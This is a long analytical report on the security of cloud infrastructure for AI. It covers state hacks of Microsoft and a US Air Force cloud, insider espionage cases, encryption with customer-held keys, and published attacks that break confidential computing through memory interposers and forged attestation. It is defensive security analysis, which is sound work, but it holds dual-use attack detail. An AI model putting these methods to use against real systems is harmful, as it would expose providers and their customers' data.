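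The test account gave the hackers control of an old test application that still had wide permissions in Microsoft's corporate network. They used it to create more applications and gave these access to employees' mailboxes. They then copied emails from senior managers and from security and legal staff, looking first for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began, and disclosed it a week later. In March the company said the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems. Some emails contained passwords or keys that customers had shared with Microsoft. In April CISA ordered American government agencies to look for and replace exposed credentials if the hackers had taken their correspondence.

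The SVR runs some of the world's most capable hacking operations, but it got into Microsoft by guessing a weak password. Microsoft said in March that it had found no evidence of a breach in the systems it runs for customers. The intrusion was still useful for spying on customers, because support emails can reveal customers' passwords and security weaknesses.

In September 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema published details of a flaw in Entra ID that could have done more damage than either of these attacks. Organisations use Entra ID to manage who can log in to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's own services used "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users, and an old programming interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from.

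Mollema could therefore request a token in a test account and use it to pose as an administrator at almost any other organisation that used Entra ID. An attacker would have needed the organisation's public identifier and a user's internal number, which could be guessed. As an administrator, the attacker could have created accounts, changed permissions and then opened the organisation's email and files. The tokens worked for 24 hours, and nobody could cancel them early. The victim's logs would have recorded nothing until the attacker changed something.

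Mollema reported the flaw to Microsoft in July 2025, and the company fixed it within days. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused it, but customers cannot check for themselves, because an attacker who only read their data through the old interface would have left nothing in their logs.

The flaw resembles the one that Storm-0558 used. In both cases, part of Microsoft's cloud accepted a token without checking that it was valid for the account. Microsoft corrected the mistake in its mail system in 2023 but left a similar one in an older interface for two more years. A state that found it before Mollema could have gained access to a large share of the world's organisations without stealing a key.

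### The breach of Cloud One

In November 2026, Reuters cited five anonymous sources as saying that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). The Air Force did not confirm the breach, and Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had stolen anything. Three days later, *US Air Force Cloud One Hacked* (Abdullahi, 2026) still treated important details as unconfirmed. Nobody has publicly attributed the attack to a state.

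Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google, and runs scores of Air Force applications. One application collects air-defence radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites. According to one source, the hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane. In theory they could have checked whether military aircraft were ready to fly or followed the movement of spare parts, but it is unclear whether they did.

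Staff discovered the intrusion during an upgrade, about a month before the report. Cloud One's managers had claimed a "100% success rate" against attacks in 2023. After the discovery, the Air Force stopped moving applications to the platform and blocked updates to those already on it. This kept personnel from fixing newly published flaws in their software, which may have made further breaches easier.

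Hackers reportedly breached Cloud One, a US Air Force platform that the contractor Leidos runs under an order worth $454.9 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Hackers breached the US Air Force’s Cloud One platform, Reuters reports*). The reports do not say that hackers broke into Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle. A customer that builds its own management system on top of a commercial cloud gives attackers another control plane to target, which the cloud provider's security does not necessarily protect. Reuters did not specify whether the flaw was in custom software or in a product that other organisations also use (Deutscher, 2026, *Hackers reportedly breach key US Air Force cloud platform*). If it was in a common product, those organisations may be vulnerable too.

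That month, attackers also exploited a flaw in Azure API Management, a Microsoft service that controls how programs connect to a company's systems, to steal credentials that customers had stored there (Zorz, 2026, *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets*). The targets included the Norwegian energy companies Equinor and Skagerak Energi (Kovacs, 2026, *Azure Flaw Exploited to Target Secrets at Norwegian Energy Firms*). Energy companies are common targets for spies, but *Microsoft Fixes Azure API Management Classic Flaw as Actor Targets Customer Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the attacker as unknown. It also says that only improperly secured systems were at risk.

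*Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) reports another breach, which exposed data about organisations that use Entra, along with their administrators' email addresses. This information does not give an attacker access to files, but it could help them choose whom to deceive.

### Neglected systems and missing logs

| Case | Weakness that mattered most | Time inside | Who noticed |
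|---|---|---|---|
| MUSCULAR | Private links without encryption | Unknown | Neither company; Snowden leaked it |
| Aurora | A zero-day in a web browser | Probably months | Google |
| Salt Typhoon | Known flaws and stolen logins | Years | CISA, on federal networks |
| Exchange Online | A seven-year-old key and a missing check | At least six weeks | The State Department |
| Midnight Blizzard | A weak password on a test account | About seven weeks | Microsoft |
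| Cloud One | An unidentified software flaw | Unknown | Staff doing an upgrade |

Most of the weaknesses in these cases were ordinary. Microsoft could have retired the old key and closed the test account, and the phone companies could have installed updates that already existed. Google knew how to encrypt its private links before it did so. These cases support Joyce's claim that states rarely need zero-days to enter a large network.

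Some intrusions took more than simple mistakes. Aurora depended on a zero-day, at least at the start, and in 2023 Microsoft did not know that its mail system accepted consumer keys. Without that flaw, Storm-0558 would have been limited to personal accounts. Simple mistakes are also probably less important than the public record suggests, since operations that use rare methods are less likely to come to light.

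In several of the breaches, weak logging delayed discovery and left victims unable to tell what they had lost. Microsoft cannot say how its key disappeared, and most of its customers could not see who had opened their mailboxes. The Board recommended that providers give customers logs of such access at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also recommended that providers keep records of access to their most important keys for at least two years after a key expires. These measures would make a long, secret intrusion harder to maintain, though they would not keep a state out.

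The most detailed cases involve Microsoft, and none involves a state breaking into Amazon's own systems. This does not mean that Amazon or Google is safe. Microsoft runs email for much of the American government, so it holds the messages that foreign services most want to read. It also has many old systems that it cannot easily switch off. Amazon and Google may well be better protected against forged tokens, but a state could have got into their systems another way without anyone noticing.

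Google did not discover MUSCULAR, and Microsoft learned about Storm-0558 only because one customer had bought a log that showed the intrusion and written its own alert. The Board found that some types of business data, at Microsoft and at other providers, had no comparable log. Providers do not always disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help, so outsiders cannot count how many each company has had.

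No public inquiry has examined Amazon or Google as closely as the Cyber Safety Review Board examined Microsoft. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon.

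## Insiders: employees who are recruited, planted or coerced

An insider is a person whose job gives access to a system. An insider who copies a file does not have to steal a key or forge a token, and the provider's logs show an employee apparently doing normal work. (Whether a cloud provider's staff are also insiders of the AI companies that rent its machines is disputed.)

A state may recruit an employee with bribes or flattery, get its own agent hired, or coerce an employee by threatening relatives or using a law that makes refusal a crime. Other insiders act alone, usually for money, and find a buyer later. A background check might expose a planted agent, but not someone a state recruits three years after the check. A coerced employee may have a clean record and no unexplained income.

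An employee who acts alone can still end up serving a state. Peter Williams, a former executive of the American defence company L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two thefts of trade secrets. In February 2026 the United States imposed related sanctions on people and companies, some in Russia, for acquiring and distributing harmful "cyber tools", according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026).

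### Saudi Arabia's sources at Twitter

In June 2014 Ahmad Abouammo, who looked after prominent Middle Eastern users at Twitter, arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi visitors. The group included Bader Binasaker, a close aide of Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal judgment in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), Binasaker began with routine requests, such as a verification badge for the prince's account. In December he met Abouammo in London and gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

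Back in San Francisco, Abouammo repeatedly looked up that account in an internal tool that showed users' email addresses, phone numbers and network addresses. Binasaker sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in Abouammo's father's name in February 2015, and sent the same amount twice more after Abouammo left Twitter that May.

Abouammo told the FBI that he had also introduced Binasaker to Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter. The FBI alleged that the scheme exposed the data of more than 6,000 accounts. The Jerusalem Post reported that Saudi police had asked Twitter to disclose the data of at least 33 of them. So Saudi Arabia seems to have used insiders partly to get data it could not get by requesting it from Twitter.

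Twitter received a warning about Alzabarah in late 2015 and questioned him. He left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* (2019). He then took a job at the prince's foundation.

In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five. Investigators never recovered his encrypted messages to Binasaker, so the evidence that he passed on the data was circumstantial. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*). The appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing. Abouammo left prison in June 2025 (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter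 employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). A year later, the Supreme Court overturned only his conviction for faking an invoice, because prosecutors had tried that charge in the wrong state.

Saudi Arabia spent less than $350,000 on Abouammo, well within the budget RAND assumes for a crime syndicate. The users risked serious harm. At the sentencing, a woman testified that the Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, a Red Cross worker, over satirical tweets. It is unclear which employee, if either, had exposed his account.

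### Linwei Ding and Google's AI files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models.

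During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could give them an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

The original indictment accused Ding of pasting text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google eventually noticed and reported the theft (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*), but Ding was still able to download the material 19 months after he began uploading it.

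In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to his application for a government "talent plan" in Shanghai and argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August but left the theft convictions in place. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give officials the secrets. The evidence suggested only that he eventually wanted to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by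 US judge* (2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years' supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the size of the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000.

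Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

On the evidence the judge accepted, Ding acted alone, but the Chinese state could still have gained from the theft. It advertises grants for people who bring expertise to China, which gives employees abroad a reason to approach it. If Ding had taken the files to his company in China, the National Intelligence Law would have obliged that company to help the intelligence services on request.

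### North Koreans in remote jobs

North Korea has placed large numbers of IT workers in Western companies under false names. A worker applies for a remote job using an American's stolen identity. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where an accomplice keeps it running, and the worker controls it from abroad. The worker therefore appears to be logging in from the United States.

Christina Chapman ran one such "laptop farm" from her home in Arizona. Her operation used the identities of 68 Americans to get work at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

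The regime mainly wants the wages, but the workers also get access to their employers' systems. In June 2025 American prosecutors said that someone in another such scheme had opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Ordinary hiring checks do not reliably catch these workers. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired one as a software engineer in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing wrong because the worker had stolen a real person's identity. KnowBe4's security staff caught the worker only because the new laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived.

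RAND's experts gave criminals little chance of planting a job candidate, but North Korea has shown that even a poor state can do it cheaply and hundreds of times when employers hire without meeting the candidate. Most of these jobs probably give no access to anything like a cloud provider's signing keys. To get more access, a planted employee has to earn promotion or break into other systems from the inside, and might manage either given years to try.

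### Engineers in China and their escorts

In July 2025 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Only American citizens with security clearances could handle the department's most sensitive data, so Microsoft had cleared citizens, known as "digital escorts", supervise the engineers. The engineers sent commands to the escorts, who entered them into the department's systems. The arrangement had lasted nearly a decade.

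The escorts often knew much less about the systems than the engineers they supervised, and a former Microsoft engineer told ProPublica that the escorts would not have recognised a malicious script. There were about 50 escorts, some earning as little as $18 an hour, according to ProPublica figures cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

According to Fox News, Microsoft said its support staff abroad had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". That may be true, but an engineer who writes commands for an escort who cannot understand them has a good deal of indirect control. Microsoft also said it used approval procedures and automated code reviews, which might catch some malicious changes that an escort would miss.

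Experts told ProPublica that Chinese citizens could hardly refuse a direct request from the security services. China could therefore have coerced these engineers even if none of them was greedy or disloyal. No public evidence shows that it did, or that any of the engineers stole data or planted code.

Microsoft stopped using teams in China for the Defense Department within days of the first report. ProPublica then found that it had also used staff in China to maintain cloud systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention engineers in China or any other foreign country. In September the Defense Department banned suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep digital records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according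 to ProPublica.

### Felten's argument about court orders

In 2013 the American government demanded that Lavabit, an encrypted email service Edward Snowden had used, hand over a master key that would have opened any user's data. Stanford CIS (2013), a law centre, inferred from a public statement by the owner, Ladar Levison, that the demand came with a gag order. Levison closed the company in August. Critics, including the judge, blamed Lavabit for designing a system that resisted court orders.

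Ed Felten, a computer scientist, defended building systems that cannot comply with court orders in *A Court Order is an Insider Attack*, published by Princeton's CITP. Felten asked readers to imagine an employee at Lavabit who receives a court order, copies a user's data and gives it to the government. At a second company, "Guavabit", an employee who has been bribed or threatened by a drug cartel does the same for the cartel. Both employees take identical steps, and the companies' computers cannot detect their motives or where the data will go. Felten concluded that any technical measure that prevents one kind of access must prevent the other, so companies' good reasons to protect users against corrupt employees are also good reasons to build systems that cannot comply with a court order.

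The argument works for a single employee copying data, but a court order binds the whole company. *A Court Order Is an Insider Attack* (Schneier, 2013) endorsed Felten's post, and a reader, John Schilling, objected that managers who discovered the cartel's source would try to stop the copying. Managers who received a court order would instead help with the copying and conceal it. They could tell a second employee to approve the access, switch off an alert or assign a more skilled engineer. A corrupt employee has to get past these colleagues and controls without management's help.

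| Defence | Against a corrupt or coerced employee | Against an order to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The customer encrypts data before upload and keeps the key | The employee can copy only ciphertext | The company can hand over only ciphertext |
| The company deletes data it does not need | The employee cannot copy it | The company cannot produce it |
| A colleague must approve access | The employee needs an accomplice or a convincing excuse | Managers can tell both people to comply |
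| The customer must approve support access | The employee needs another way in | The company may exempt legal demands |
| The company logs all access | The log may expose the employee | A gag can keep the entry from the customer |
| Lawyers review each request | The employee does not ask them | They can ask a court to narrow or cancel the order |

Felten is therefore right about measures that prevent the company itself from reading the data, but wrong about those that make employees check one another. One of Felten's readers suggested a partial exception, in which several employees in different countries would have to act together to release data. A court could order them all to comply but might be unable to punish those abroad.

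Legal review also limits how much data a state gets. A judge can restrict a warrant to one account, while a bribed employee may copy as much as the state will pay for. But if a court order bars the provider from telling the customer about it, the customer may be as unaware of the order as they would be of a bribe.

Freedom to Tinker (2013), the blog that published Felten's post, followed it with an article about email that can resist insiders. According to the article, the technology had existed for decades, but readers would not want to use it. One reason, given by readers of Schneier's blog, is that encrypted mail is hard to search.

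### Controls on employees

The simplest control is to give employees only the access their jobs require. FBI agent Wu (2019) stated in *Criminal Complaint* that neither Abouammo nor Alzabarah needed users' private information for his work. After December 2015, Twitter restricted access to employees who did need it. If it had done so two years earlier, Saudi Arabia would have had to recruit someone from a smaller and probably more careful team.

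An engineer who needs to repair a customer's database can also be given access that expires automatically after a few hours. A state that recruits the engineer then has to wait for a suitable repair job or have the engineer invent one, which adds a false statement to the record.

Logs record who opened what. Twitter's logs helped convict Abouammo, but they did not protect users because nobody acted on them in time. An automatic limit on how many accounts an employee could open would have made it much harder to go through thousands. Such limits are less useful against an employee who wants one file and has a plausible reason to open it.

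Some providers let customers approve support access. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs to see a customer's data generally has to wait for the customer to agree. This protects customers from a curious or corrupt engineer, but Microsoft makes exceptions for some emergencies and for legal demands such as court orders.

Amazon goes further with its Nitro servers, which are meant to leave operators no way to log in. AWS says that no administrative command can read a customer's data there and that no employee can put new software directly on a host. A 2023 review by NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine these claims. This is better evidence than Amazon's word alone, but a design review cannot show what every machine is running today. It also does not cover a customer's own employees, who can open the data in the normal way.

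If the Nitro claims hold, bribing a data-centre technician or a support engineer would achieve very little. A state would do better to recruit someone who writes or approves the Nitro software. Far fewer people do that work, so Amazon can vet and watch them more closely. (A draft standard for AI companies, SL5, would add stricter vetting.)

### Why the size of the group matters

Suppose each person with access to a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of secretly working for a state, regardless of whether anyone else does. In a group of 50, the chance that nobody does is 0.999^50, or about 95 per cent, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance that at least one person does.

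| People with access | Chance of at least one compromised person | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 71% |

The 0.1 per cent figure is only an illustration, because nobody outside the intelligence services knows the true rate. If it were 0.01 per cent, the larger group would have a 22 per cent chance of containing a compromised person. Reducing the number of people with access helps at either rate.

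With two-person approval, one compromised employee is no longer enough. In the group of 50, the risk falls from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 840. In the group of 2,500, it falls only from 92 to 71 per cent if employees can choose who approves their requests, because two compromised employees could approve each other's. If approval had to come from a separate group of ten, the chance that both groups included a compromised person would be about 0.9 per cent. A company with thousands of engineers therefore gains much more from two-person approval if it limits who can approve.

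These figures also depend on the assumption that an honest approver would refuse a bad request. The escorts had to enter each command themselves, but many could not tell whether it was safe. Approvers who do understand the system may still approve almost everything if they see a hundred requests a day.

The weakest assumption is that employees are compromised independently of one another. One recruit can lead a state to another, as when Abouammo introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker. States also choose their targets. If only three people can release a key, an intelligence service can spend its whole budget on them, so each may face a much higher risk than an ordinary engineer. Malware on honest employees' laptops can have the same effect as disloyalty, and one campaign may infect several laptops.

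Legal coercion can affect a whole team at once. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a state will compel all 50 engineers in one office to help it. The chance that the office contains a compromised person is then only 0.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the independent case. But if it happens, everyone is compromised, and requiring two approvals, or even ten, from within that office adds no protection. Placing the approvers in a different country would force the state to recruit someone there as well, unless it could order the company to change the approval rule.

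## Encryption, customer-held keys and confidential computing

Vetting, logs and second approvals restrain employees, but managers who receive a legal order can override these controls. A customer would be safer if the provider could not read the data. Encryption can achieve this for some uses of a cloud, depending on who holds the keys and where the data is decrypted.

Default encryption at rest protects data if a disk is stolen, but not from access by an administrator or under a legal order, because the provider holds the keys.

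### Keys that the customer holds

Large cloud providers give customers different degrees of control over their encryption keys. In the weakest arrangement, the customer creates a key and sets the rules for using it, but the key stays in the provider's hardware. The provider's machines decrypt the data until the customer disables the key, so a court could order the provider to use the key.

A customer can also keep the key in its own building. Suppose the Lyon firm runs a key server in its office. In outline, Google's storage system creates a data key, encrypts part of the firm's design file with it, and sends the data key to the firm's server. The server wraps (encrypts) the data key with a master key that never leaves the office, and sends it back. Google stores the wrapped key beside the file and erases the unwrapped copy. When an engineer opens the file, Google sends the wrapped key to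 the server, which checks the request and returns the unwrapped data key. Google then decrypts the file.

If Google received a warrant for the file while nobody was using it, Google could hand over only ciphertext. To decrypt the file, it would have to ask the firm's server for the data key. Google can attach a reason to each such request, and the firm can set its server to refuse requests made to comply with legal demands. The request would also alert the firm, which is a problem for an agency that wants secrecy.

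The agency would have a better chance if it waited until an engineer opened the file. Google's machines then hold both the data key and the readable file, and an order that covers future data, such as a Section 702 directive, might require Google to copy the file. The firm's server would record a normal request, and the firm cannot check that Google erases the data key afterwards.

The strictest arrangement is for the firm to encrypt the file before uploading it and never send Google a key. A state would then have to target the firm's computers or staff in Lyon. But Google can do little with the encrypted file except store it, and if the firm loses the key, it can no longer read the file.

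Google could not search a file encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. A search service finds a word by comparing it with the text or with an index built from the text, and good encryption makes text look random. Training an AI model also requires readable data, because the training program adjusts the model's weights to fit patterns in the data, and ciphertext has no patterns to learn. An AI company can store training data in a cloud under its own key, but it has to decrypt the data on the machines that do the training.

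Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. The customer does not have to trust the provider, its staff or its hardware to keep the data secret. However, the calculations typically take thousands of times as long as ordinary ones, or longer. Companies use the method for small tasks such as looking up an entry in a database, and nobody trains large AI models with it.

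### Protected memory and attestation

Confidential computing is much faster because the processor works on readable data inside hardware designed to keep the machine's operator out. Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the provider's software never has, and prevent that software from changing the memory.

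The customer also needs attestation, which lets it check that it is dealing with a protected machine and not an imitation. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs a report containing it. The signing key comes from a secret inside the chip, and the chip maker vouches for the key with a chain of certificates that ends at the maker's own root certificate (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The customer checks the signature, the certificates and the measurement.

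If everything matches, the Lyon firm's key server can send the data key directly to the protected machine over an encrypted connection. This closes the gap that remained when the firm only held the key, because the key now goes to a program the firm has checked. If the hardware works as intended, Google could copy only encrypted memory in response to an order.

With confidential computing, the customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud provider. The chip maker designs the processor, issues the certificates and writes the firmware, the software built into the chip. Intel and AMD are both American, so a European customer that adopts confidential computing to escape American law still depends on a company the American government can give orders to. There is no public case of the government ordering a chip maker to certify a fake machine as genuine, but the customer would have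 little chance of noticing if it did.

### AI chips

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for AI chips with its H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how it works. The chip depends on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which prepares the data and sends it to the chip over an encrypted link. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture, and the chip uses keys derived from such secrets to sign its own attestation report.

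Nvidia keeps most of the design secret, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, published fragments and the messages passed between its parts. They also note that Nvidia does not promise protection against someone who opens the chip's package to probe it. Such an attack is difficult and would probably destroy the chip, but a state could afford to lose a few chips.

The H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other H100s unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Encrypting the links matters for large models, which companies have to split across several chips.

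Confidential computing slows AI work less than it used to. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same tasks with and without it on one machine with eight Blackwell chips. Answering users' requests was about 1 to 3 per cent slower with well-configured software, but could be 30 to 40 per cent slower with standard software. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower because the chips exchange more data and have to encrypt all of it.

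A penalty of that size would add more than $10 million to a $100 million training run. The true figure could be higher, because the largest runs use thousands of chips in many machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. Cost may therefore be a good reason for an AI company to leave training unprotected, but it is a weak reason to leave customers' conversations unprotected.

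### Cheap attacks on the hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke these protections with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed one such attack, Battering RAM, with colleagues in Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes it alongside WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue. The WireTap researchers then extended their work to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent of these attacks.

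| Attack | Equipment | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | A secret signing key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
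| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | The same three systems, with DDR5 memory | On Intel TDX, the readable memory of a protected machine and forged attestation reports |

(SGX is an older Intel system that protects single programs.)

An earlier study estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. All four attacks are now possible within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its lowest class of attacker, although developing them took expert teams. The DDRop researchers have published their designs, so others can skip much of that work.

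The attacker's harder task is to gain control of the server's software and install the board. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop needs only one brief visit and that the attacker can do everything else through software. The researchers read another virtual machine's memory only in TDX's default mode, but they forged their own machine's attestation even in the stricter mode.

The makers cannot easily fix the weakness. To encrypt the large memory of a cloud server at a reasonable speed, they left out protections that Intel's older desktop version had. The processor therefore cannot check whether encrypted data is current, and the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same ciphertext. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so customers will have to wait for new ones.

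Forged attestation is more worrying than the theft of one machine's memory, because an attacker with the attestation key from a single genuine server can sign reports for computers that have no protection. Chuang and colleagues showed this for AI by running programs without any protection while passing Nvidia's attestation checks. A state could buy a server and extract its key in a laboratory without entering the provider's building.

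The state would then have to make the customer connect to its own computer instead of the genuine one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers at TU Dresden found a way to do something similar. They tested seven methods of tying an attestation report to a particular connection, and none stopped an attacker from silently redirecting the customer to a compromised machine. The flaw affected Private Processing, the system Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp. A provider or state that controls the network would be well placed to exploit the flaw.

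### Attacks through software alone

Other attacks need only control of the software that runs beneath the customer's machine, not physical access. The provider's administrators have this control, as does an intruder who takes over the host. *Mior* (2026) let such an attacker read and change the memory of protected AMD machines and forge their attestation reports. *SKYFALL* also extracted data from protected AMD machines. Researchers found that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from a protected Intel machine by monitoring how it uses shared parts of the processor. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance.

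Chip makers can often fix software flaws with an update. In 2025 Google's engineers spent five months examining two features of TDX with Intel and found five vulnerabilities, all of which Intel has since patched, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. After an update, a customer can refuse to send keys to a machine whose attestation report shows old firmware.

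That check fails if an attacker has the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. An attacker who has it could make an outdated machine look updated. Customers who don't trust their provider would be wise to avoid that generation of processors.

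### An adversary who owns the building

Intel and AMD both responded to WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail by saying that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures to TEE.fail.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer that mainly fears hackers or other customers on the same machine, since neither can normally enter the data centre. It fits less well with how the makers describe the technology. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), written for Intel, says that TDX aims to protect data even against "malicious insiders", but an insider who works in the server room can carry out the physical attacks that Intel excludes.

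A provider can open its own servers at any time, and a host state can send police or make the provider admit state technicians. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker might install a DDRop board through legally compelled access, corrupt staff or tampering during delivery. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", but most customers adopt confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the provider.

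Suppose the Lyon firm runs its design software on a protected machine in Frankfurt, and the German government wants the data. Confidential computing prevents the provider's staff from copying the machine's memory from their desks, so someone would have to physically tamper with the server and keep it secret. A state that wanted everything in the data centre would have to do this to thousands of servers, and a technician might find one of the boards used for the tampering.

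However, a state may need to tamper with only one server to reach a single target, because a cooperating provider could place the firm's virtual machine on that server. An American agency would find this harder, because it would need the provider to tamper with hardware in Germany. None of the American powers to demand data clearly covers that.

Sakurai proposes that the organisation that owns a server should sign a certificate for the unique identifier of its processor. A customer could then check that an attestation report came from a machine in Google's possession, for example, which would stop a state from using a key it had extracted from a server in its own laboratory. The check takes only a few milliseconds. But the proposal assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's machines. It does not help a customer who fears Google or the host state, because the certificate only confirms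 that Google has the machine.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is probably the best-known attempt to run AI this way for the public. Apple launched it in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone's processor. Apple promises that nobody but the user, not even its own staff, can read the data, and that the servers do not keep it. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it.

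Apple originally designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, praised parts of the design but warned that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". An order to Apple could in principle reach every part of the system.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to data centres it does not own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says some new features run on Google Cloud with Nvidia's chips, and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work at Google, add that Intel took part. This divides control between several companies, so a corrupt employee at one of them can probably do less harm. It gives less protection against the United States government, because all four companies are American. The servers are also in data centres run by Google, whereas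 Apple made the privacy promise to users.

Apple's original design makes targeted spying harder, even for someone who can open a server. It hides the user's identity from the systems that distribute requests, so an attacker cannot easily send one person's requests to a tampered server. If a state had tampered with 1 per cent of the servers and the system distributed requests at random, a person who made 100 requests would have about a 63 per cent chance of exposing at least one. The state would still get only a small sample of that person's requests, mixed with those of strangers.

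The Lyon firm could not use this defence for its design software, because a provider has to know which customer is renting each machine it runs. The defence works best for short requests that any server can answer and then delete, such as questions to a chatbot.

A 2025 paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describes a similar approach called confidential inference, which means running an AI model without exposing the data to the operator. Users' prompts would stay encrypted until they reached a protected environment that had proved which software it was running. The same environment could protect the model weights from the cloud provider. The paper covers design principles and risks, so it does not show that Anthropic handles ordinary Claude conversations this way.

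The hardware also limits how far an AI company can rely on confidential computing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs still depends on the main processor, whose protections the interposer attacks broke.

### When the provider writes the update

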